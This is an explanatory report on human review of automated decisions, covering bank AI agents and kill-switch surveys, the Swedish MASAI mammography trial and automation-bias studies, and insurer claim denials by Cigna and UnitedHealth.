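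Several of these points match measures that banks described to Reuters. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document which data and systems an agent can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For more consequential uses, the bank may also test how it would suspend the agent and recover. The choice between human-in-the-loop review and human-on-the-loop supervision can depend on factors such as whether an action can be reversed and how many actions there are.

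The framework repeatedly says "may" because it creates no requirements, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework partly answers the critics by giving examiners a common list of topics, but examiners still have no minimum standard that banks must meet.

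How much that matters depends partly on examiners' other powers. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that they already have the tools. But other recent policies have made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap those policies because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

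### Human review in Singapore and Britain

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, included generative AI and agents in the guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Under the proposal, a financial institution would list its uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Human oversight and other controls would have to be proportionate to the rating, but the proposal does not require a person to approve every output. Breaking the authority's guidelines is not an offence in itself, but they have more force than the American guidance because the authority can consider a breach when it assesses an institution's risk.

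Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took another approach in 2025 with AI Live Testing, a scheme in which selected firms try out AI under real market conditions with the regulator's support. The scheme resembles a staged release. The regulator did not add a rule on human review because it relied on existing duties to customers and the personal accountability of senior managers. British data-protection law lets customers ask for human intervention in significant, fully automated decisions, such as a refused loan. This review happens only after the decision and on request, so it does little for customers who do not realise that something went wrong.

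None of these regimes requires human approval of each action. The consultancy Deloitte warns that having a person check every step may be insufficient or even counterproductive for agents, and would remove much of the efficiency gain. Where a bank places a reviewer matters as much as whether it has one. For example, an agent that collects overdue debts might select customers for a reduced settlement and then write the offers. A reviewer who sees only the finished offers can correct a wrong amount, but will never see the customers the agent wrongly left out.

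Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) recommends checkpoints within such workflows for this kind of decision. In the survey behind it, 34 per cent of respondents chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, ahead of misaligned incentives, a lack of skills and unauthorised use of AI.

### Do 72 per cent of banks lack a kill switch?

A widely repeated claim about kill switches comes from the same survey, but the survey does not support the headline of Crosman's (2026) article about it, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

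Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 and asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was *least prepared*. They could choose one of four:

| Area | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.8% |
| Kill-switch protocols | 34.4% |
| Compensating customers or preparing for attacks (two separate options) | 27.8% |

The 72 per cent figure is the sum of the first two rows. A respondent whose bank had a kill switch could still choose the second row if the bank was even better prepared in the other areas, and one whose bank had no kill switch could choose the first. The answers therefore do not measure the share of banks that lack a kill switch, which could be above or below 34 per cent. The survey also counted people rather than banks, and several respondents may work for the same bank.

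Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software and services to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared. Its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), claimed more than the survey question asked when it stated that 34.35 per cent of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The survey is still a useful sign of where bank staff see weaknesses. Few chose the other two areas, but that does not mean their banks are well prepared there.

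A kill switch also needs someone with the authority to use it. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that a bank must decide who that is before an incident, because a model can repeat the same fault across thousands of decisions while people work out who is in charge.

Some failures never become obvious enough for anyone to shut the system down. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji, a former head of innovation at the FDIC, worries more about a model that drifts and makes slightly wrong decisions for months. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 5,000 decisions a day at an even pace. If every decision suddenly goes wrong and staff stop the agent after an hour, it makes about 210 bad decisions. If its error rate instead creeps up from 1 to 1.5 per cent, it makes only 25 extra errors a day, but 4,500 over six months.

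Finding the slower fault requires regular checks. If staff check 100 randomly chosen decisions a day and recognise every error, they need about 2,800 checks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That takes four weeks, in which the agent makes about 700 extra errors. Checking 400 a day would cut the delay to one week and the extra errors to about 175, with almost none of that reduction due to the kill switch.

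### Evidence from tests and from losses

The most relevant attack figures come from simulated tasks, in which strict data policies and narrower permissions sharply reduced successful attacks (Garby and colleagues; Alhindi). Both results support the banks' general approach, but neither experiment tested a bank's real agents.

American Banker's essay cites a more alarming but less well-supported finding by Galileo, which sells AI monitoring tools, that one compromised agent "poisoned 87%" of later decision-making within four hours. The essay does not give the number of agents or describe the boundaries between them. A chain in which every agent accepts the previous one's output unchecked would almost inevitably produce a high figure, so the number cannot be applied to a bank that separates its agents.

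Evidence on actual harm is weaker still. The accounts of the banks' measures contain no figures on losses before and after. Banks had no such incidents before they tightened their controls either, so the absence of incidents is not evidence that the measures work. It is also weak evidence about the underlying risk. If 20 similar banks each ran agents for a year without an incident, that would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 14 per cent per bank.

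Banks would also struggle to tell whether the separation caused any later fall in losses. One of Reuters's sources said the Hugging Face breach had made banks warier of adopting the newest models, so banks may have reduced their risk partly by using less capable agents or using agents less. A bank could learn more by introducing a new control in some departments before others and comparing their losses and blocked actions. It could also plant forbidden requests in an isolated copy of its systems, count how many each boundary stops, and time how long staff take to disconnect the agent.

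## Breast cancer screening: AI and radiologists in a randomised trial

The evidence on actual harm is much stronger in breast cancer screening than in banking. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI, then counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), because a second reader notices some cancers that the first overlooks. The gain is small. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300. Almost all the images are normal, and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether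 an AI could pick out the women who need a second reader.

### How the AI's score set the number of readers

Women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden took part unless they opted out, which only 0.2 per cent did. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer assigned her at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

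Radiologists in the AI group knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists turned these marks on only after viewing the images without them. If a score was in the top 1 per cent, they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

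This was human-in-the-loop review, except that a score below 10 removed the second reader without anyone's approval. A radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman, but a cancer that the AI scored too low got less human attention than it would have in the control group. The researchers therefore planned an early safety check and could stop the trial if detection in the AI group fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5.

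### Cancers found, false alarms and workload

The safety check covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women screened, so the feared drop in detection had not happened. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5 per cent of the women screened were recalled and turned out not to have cancer.

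Lång and colleagues also broke down the AI group's results by score:

| AI's score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The AI produced no score for another 306 women, who had standard double reading. Among the remaining 99 per cent of women, the system concentrated the second reader's time on the 7 per cent who had 85 per cent of the detected cancers.

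*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported results for all the women followed. The increase in cancers found was now 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent), so chance was an unlikely explanation.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
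| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings and had only seven more false alarms. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, the 48,444 readings saved would have taken one radiologist about 970 hours.

Finding more cancers does not help every woman diagnosed, because some cancers would never have caused symptoms and surgery for those only does harm. This risk, called overdiagnosis, is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ and 53 were invasive. Each group had three cases of the least aggressive grade of the main in situ type. The lack of an increase is reassuring, but it does not show how many of the 76 women benefited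 from earlier diagnosis.

### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

An interval cancer is one that a woman or her doctor discovers after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some are new, fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen on the images. Others were visible but the readers missed them, so the interval cancer rate is the trial's closest measure of harm from missed cancers. The researchers had chosen it in advance as the main outcome.

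Because the AI arrangement saves so much work, the trial tested only whether it was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand at 20 per cent. If $R$ is the interval cancer rate in the AI group divided by the rate in the control group, the AI arrangement passes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for $R$ lies below 1.2.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. $R$ is therefore 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI arrangement passed narrowly. A trial half the size with the same rates would have had an interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.34 and failed.

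The trial gives good evidence that the AI arrangement does not miss many more cancers, but only weak evidence that it misses fewer. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, a result that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced under the words "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count is correct, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. At the control group's rate, 100,000 women would have 176 interval cancers. Taking that rate as fixed, the confidence interval runs from 62 fewer with AI to 32 more. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but these differences are also small enough to be chance.

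Gommers and colleagues found that screening caught 80.5 per cent of all known cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. But sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, cancers that would never have mattered, or the result of chance differences between the groups. If the AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, later screenings should find fewer cancers in the AI group. Nobody yet knows whether using AI in screening reduces deaths.

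### What the trial cannot separate

In MASAI, the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the scores and image marks they saw, and the instruction to recall the highest-scoring women. Because women were randomly assigned, the extra cancers found can fairly be credited to the package as a whole. The trial does not show how much each part contributed, including the human reader. Measuring the human reader's contribution would have required a third group in which the AI alone decided whom to recall.

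The detailed figures give some idea of what the radiologists contributed. Among the women in the early safety check, the AI put 490 in the top 1 per cent. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 as well would have added up to 301 false alarms to the AI group's 617, an increase of almost half. Radiologists reading alone found six cancers among the 30,464 women whom the AI rated low-risk. Letting the AI clear those women would have avoided about two-thirds of the readings in the AI group but missed the six cancers, 2.5 per cent of those found. These figures are approximate, because a few of the 301 women may have had a cancer that surfaced later.

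The setting was also favourable, because the radiologists, most of them experienced, worked at one Swedish centre with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) considers these the main obstacles to applying the result elsewhere. Non-randomised studies have found smaller but similar gains, detecting 17 and 18 per cent more cancers, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

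### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues report a much less comforting result in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

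The table gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted to match the 40 test images, of which 28 had a correct suggestion and 12 had a wrong one.

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | About 64% |
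| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | About 71% |

A reader who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. By this rough estimate, only the very experienced readers did as well. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent is the gap between reading with good AI advice and reading with bad advice, though it is often taken as the damage done by AI. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging noted. Good advice may have raised the higher figure, so the harm from a wrong suggestion, measured against no suggestion, is probably smaller than 60 percentage points. The harm is still unlikely to be small, since the same readers scored around 80 per cent on the other images.

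### Why both results can be true

The most important difference is how often the AI was wrong. If readers are right in a share $a$ of cases when the AI is right and in a share $w$ when it is wrong, and the AI errs in a share $e$ of cases, their overall accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,w$$

Suppose inexperienced readers would score 70 per cent without help, a figure that Dratsch and colleagues did not measure. With $a$ at 79.7 per cent and $w$ at 19.8 per cent, the AI helps them as long as it errs in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. At the experiment's error rate of 30 per cent, their score would fall to 62 per cent, and at an error rate of 5 per cent it would rise to 77 per cent. Automation bias is equally strong in both calculations. This may overstate the benefit of a reliable AI, because readers who rarely see it fail could become less watchful, which would lower $w$.

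Real screening software makes the most dangerous error, missing a cancer, in very few examinations. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* pooled studies of real screening mammograms. When only the highest Transpara scores counted as a warning, the AI missed a cancer in about 0.12 per cent of examinations and raised a false alarm in about 11 per cent. MASAI's readers therefore mostly had to reject false alarms, and the recall figures show that they rejected many.

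What the AI shows radiologists also matters. Dratsch's radiologists got a BI-RADS category, which they could accept or dispute, while MASAI's got a score and a mark on a particular spot, which they could examine. The studies also measured different things. Dratsch counted any wrong BI-RADS category as an error, even if it would not change the woman's care, while MASAI counted cancers.

MASAI's readers examined the images before they saw the AI's marks, which should reduce the AI's influence on them. But they already knew the risk score, so their first opinion was not independent. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low and to search harder when they knew it was high.

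Whether radiologists see the AI's rating before or after making their own may matter less than it seems. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, readers followed the wrong advice in 36 per cent of the altered cases. When they rated the image first and then saw the AI's rating, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 34 per cent. Having people commit to a judgement first, as Ghanem and Amoei and colleagues recommend, still leaves a record of what they thought before seeing the AI's rating, but in this experiment it did little to protect the final answer.

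### When the AI stays silent

A cancer that the AI fails to flag is harder for a reader to catch than a false alarm, which at least draws the eye to something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, while tracking their eye movements. The 60 examinations included 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71 per cent of those cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

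The 39 per cent directly measures how often readers caught the AI's misses, and using the AI had lowered that rate. On the 14 examinations with a false flag, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39 per cent with it and 21 per cent without.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI support. Eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and that they searched the images less intensively when the AI had missed the cancer. Focusing on the areas the AI marks saves effort when it is right, but a cancer it has missed is in the part of the image that gets less attention.

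If MASAI has a weak point, it should therefore be cancers with low AI scores, because a single radiologist reads those mammograms after being told that the risk is low. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was the one major type that the AI group found less often (31 cases against 40). The difference may well be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lobular cancers did not get lower scores. The interval cancer result limits how large any such problem can be overall.

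### People with AI compared with the better of the two

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked alone, an AI worked alone and the two worked together. On average the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

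In an invented example, an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor overrules it 12 times, correcting four errors and changing eight correct answers to wrong ones. Together they get 86 right, fewer than the AI alone. The doctor doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI to improve on its results, but the corrections must outnumber the new errors.

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and 2023, so they mostly predate today's language models. Later trials have not overturned the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. In another, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but deliberate errors in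 a model's advice still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

MASAI doesn't contradict the meta-analysis either. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people usually do better with AI than without it. We still don't know whether radiologists using AI as they did in MASAI do better than the AI alone.

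Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis because its output is easier to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, while a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on an AI may also get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent in the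 three months after.

The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But this is an early warning from a single study with no comparison group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, so other causes might explain the drop. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse of attention.

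Hospitals could still be better off using the AI even if the whole drop is real. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, by 9 percentage points in one and 14 in the other. If those gains and the six-point loss held in the same hospital, it would find adenomas in more patients overall once it used the AI in more than 30 to 40 per cent of procedures. Patients would be worse off if their doctor had to work without the AI, for instance during a fault. Power plants have the same problem when operators have to take manual control.

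MASAI provides little evidence about this danger because its radiologists stayed in practice at reading without AI throughout the trial. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so about half their sessions were without AI. Radiologists at a clinic that uses the AI for every woman would not get this practice. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time if studies show it to be safe. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the AI, according to Lund University.

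### Conditions under which review catches errors

Reviewers do best when they can check the AI's output against something other than the AI. In Pesapane's experiment, adding a heatmap of which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved the share of cases in which readers followed wrong advice, to 18 per cent when the advice came first and 17 per cent when it came second. The heatmap sessions came last, after the same readers had already seen the images twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Sánchez is more sceptical of explanations in general, because a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

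Reviewers also need the time and authority to disagree with the AI, and there should be evidence that they use that authority. Radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected about 61 per cent of the AI's strongest warnings, even though they had been told to follow these warnings unless they were obviously wrong. The radiologists were far from simply signing off whatever the computer recommended.

A clinic can better protect radiologists' independence by not showing them the AI's result. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not distract them from a cancer it had missed. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than ordinary double reading. But the arrangement saves no readings,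 so it does not ease the shortage of radiologists that MASAI was meant to relieve.

Reviewers catch some kinds of AI error more often than others, and a single average hides the difference. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, 46 per cent of those about tiny ones and only 21 per cent of those about harmless lumps. A hospital that tested its reviewers only on large deposits would expect them to correct three times as many false alarms about lumps as they actually do.

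Missed cancers are the hardest to measure because they are so rare. If a clinic gave a second reading to 5 per cent of the 36,815 women in the AI group's safety check who had only one reader, it would need about 1,840 extra readings. If a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, as in ordinary screening, the clinic should expect those readings to find less than one additional cancer. It could test readers on dozens of misses with far less work by mixing in old mammograms from women who later turned out to have cancer, much as airports project fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-rays.

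Such tests have to be repeated whenever the software changes. An editorial on Taib's study, which Hall summarises, recommends that each hospital regularly check its AI on a set of images from its own population, because readers who are used to a good system may not notice when an update makes it worse. An update can also improve the AI overall but not where help is most needed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45 per cent.

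## Health insurance denials: doctors approving automated recommendations

The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial examined every image and rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings. Doctors at American health insurers also have the last word on automated recommendations to refuse payment. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, that review took an average of 1.2 seconds.

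### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system from internal documents and interviews with former staff. The system matched codes and did not use machine learning. Software compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for certain illnesses, and marked the claim for denial if the procedure did not fit the diagnosis.

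A doctor employed by Cigna then signed the denials electronically, in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, and one doctor denied 121,000 of them. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total.

This was formally human-in-the-loop review because a doctor signed every denial, but a doctor who has not seen the patient's file cannot check the software's result against it. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the records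 and judged the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, and nobody has published the share of denials that were wrong.

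The cost of review helps explain the design. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying for every such test, and it expected the change to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a proper review cost $200 per claim, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save.

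Alan Muney, the doctor whose team developed the system, defended it by saying that reviewing each claim individually would mean hiring many more doctors to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that patients could still appeal. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to do so.

Patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Under a *Minute Order* (2026), they had until 15 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of patients, and Cigna has until 23 December to respond.

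### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the public insurance that covers older Americans. The tool estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on similar past patients.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is about five hours. That would leave almost no room for judgement if the target applied to each patient, but somewhat more if it applied to the average over many patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken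 his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

UnitedHealth has denied from the start that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage, and told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that the lawsuit had no merit. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide each one individually without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations about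 the 1 per cent target and the discipline.

Even if all of this is correct, the tool could affect who loses coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs the facility, although the company says their clinical judgement comes first. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore be checked early, and perhaps referred early to a doctor who has never seen the prediction.

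The evidence on what happened to patients is mixed. *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show that the extra denials were wrong, or that the tool caused them. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study in which the tool reduced stays of more than 30 days by 56 per cent, with no increase in deaths or readmissions. The study concluded that the tool can cut care of relatively low value. But deaths and readmissions do not measure whether patients went home unable to climb the stairs, or whether families spent their savings on further care.

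In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's contract with its customers, in which it promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, how it evaluated and disciplined the staff involved, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool.

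No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. In September she invited the parties to propose later deadlines.

The plaintiffs may not have to prove that each denial was medically wrong. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages over prices filed with a regulator.

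### What the reversal rate on appeal can show

The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed, and they call this the tool's error rate. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it at first hand, and UnitedHealth denies it. The plaintiffs put the share of patients who appeal at 0.2 per cent, but that figure comes from a different type of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

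Even an accurate reversal rate would be weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed, because patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends a record that was missing from the original request, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the information available.

If patients appeal a share $a$ of denials, a share $r$ of those appeals succeed, and every appeal is decided correctly, then the share of all denials that were wrong, $w$, can lie anywhere in the range

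$$ar \le w \le ar + (1-a)$$

Potter reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12 per cent of denials in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. If they won exactly 80 per cent, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between 9.6 per cent, which assumes every unappealed denial was correct, and 97.6 per cent, which assumes every one was wrong. The same calculation with the complaint's figures gives a range from 0.2 to almost 100 per cent.

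A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many are wrong than the reversal rate on appeal does. The inspector general of the US health department had doctors re-examine a sample of denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in June 2019. Dinerstein reports that 13 per cent of the refusals to authorise care in advance were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. This is compatible with a high reversal rate. If 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and patients appeal 120 and win 96, then 80 per cent of appeals succeed although 87 per cent of the denials were correct, and 34 patients who were entitled to care never get it. The sample covered many insurers and did not test nH Predict.

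### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so it would apply to a code-matching system like PXDX. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and cannot rely only on group data. A law Arizona passed in 2025 targets batch signing more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement.

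State laws of this kind mostly do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides them. Federal rules for those plans also require a physician or other suitable professional to review denials made on medical grounds and to consider the patient's individual circumstances.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 it began WISeR, a six-year pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, which gives them a reason to favour refusals. Medicare tries to offset this by adjusting the payments for quality and auditing decisions.

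Those audits come closest to checking the doctors' review. California requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically, but not the doctors'. None of these rules requires insurers to measure how often reviewers catch errors, or sets a minimum rate. The rules specify who must decide, and an insurer could argue that a doctor who signs a batch of denials has decided each of them.

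### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for oversight that, on the evidence, people cannot provide. The rules still make flawed systems look safe, so organisations can adopt ones they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer rather than on those who built or chose the system. Green wrote about governments, but his reasoning applies equally to insurers.

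His claim about people's abilities is too strong as a general rule. Experiments on automation bias support it, but the radiologists in the Swedish trial rejected weak warnings, and the independent doctor who read the vitamin D patient's records found the error. Cigna's doctors are a poor test of the claim because they did not open the files.

A study of reviewers who did read the files gives Green some support. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten licensed therapists who audit other therapists' notes for Headway, an American network of mental health providers that employs some of the researchers. The auditors pass or fail each note on 13 points, such as whether the therapist asked about suicidal thoughts. They reviewed 9,711 notes without AI between April and July 2025, and 2,677 in the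 next two months with a language model's recommendations and reasons on the screen.

The average pass rate rose by only about 2 per cent, but the changes for individual auditors ranged from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 35 per cent. The big changes in pass rates were on points where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90 per cent of the time. For example, auditors passed fewer treatment plans and more trauma histories. The average review time fell from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes.

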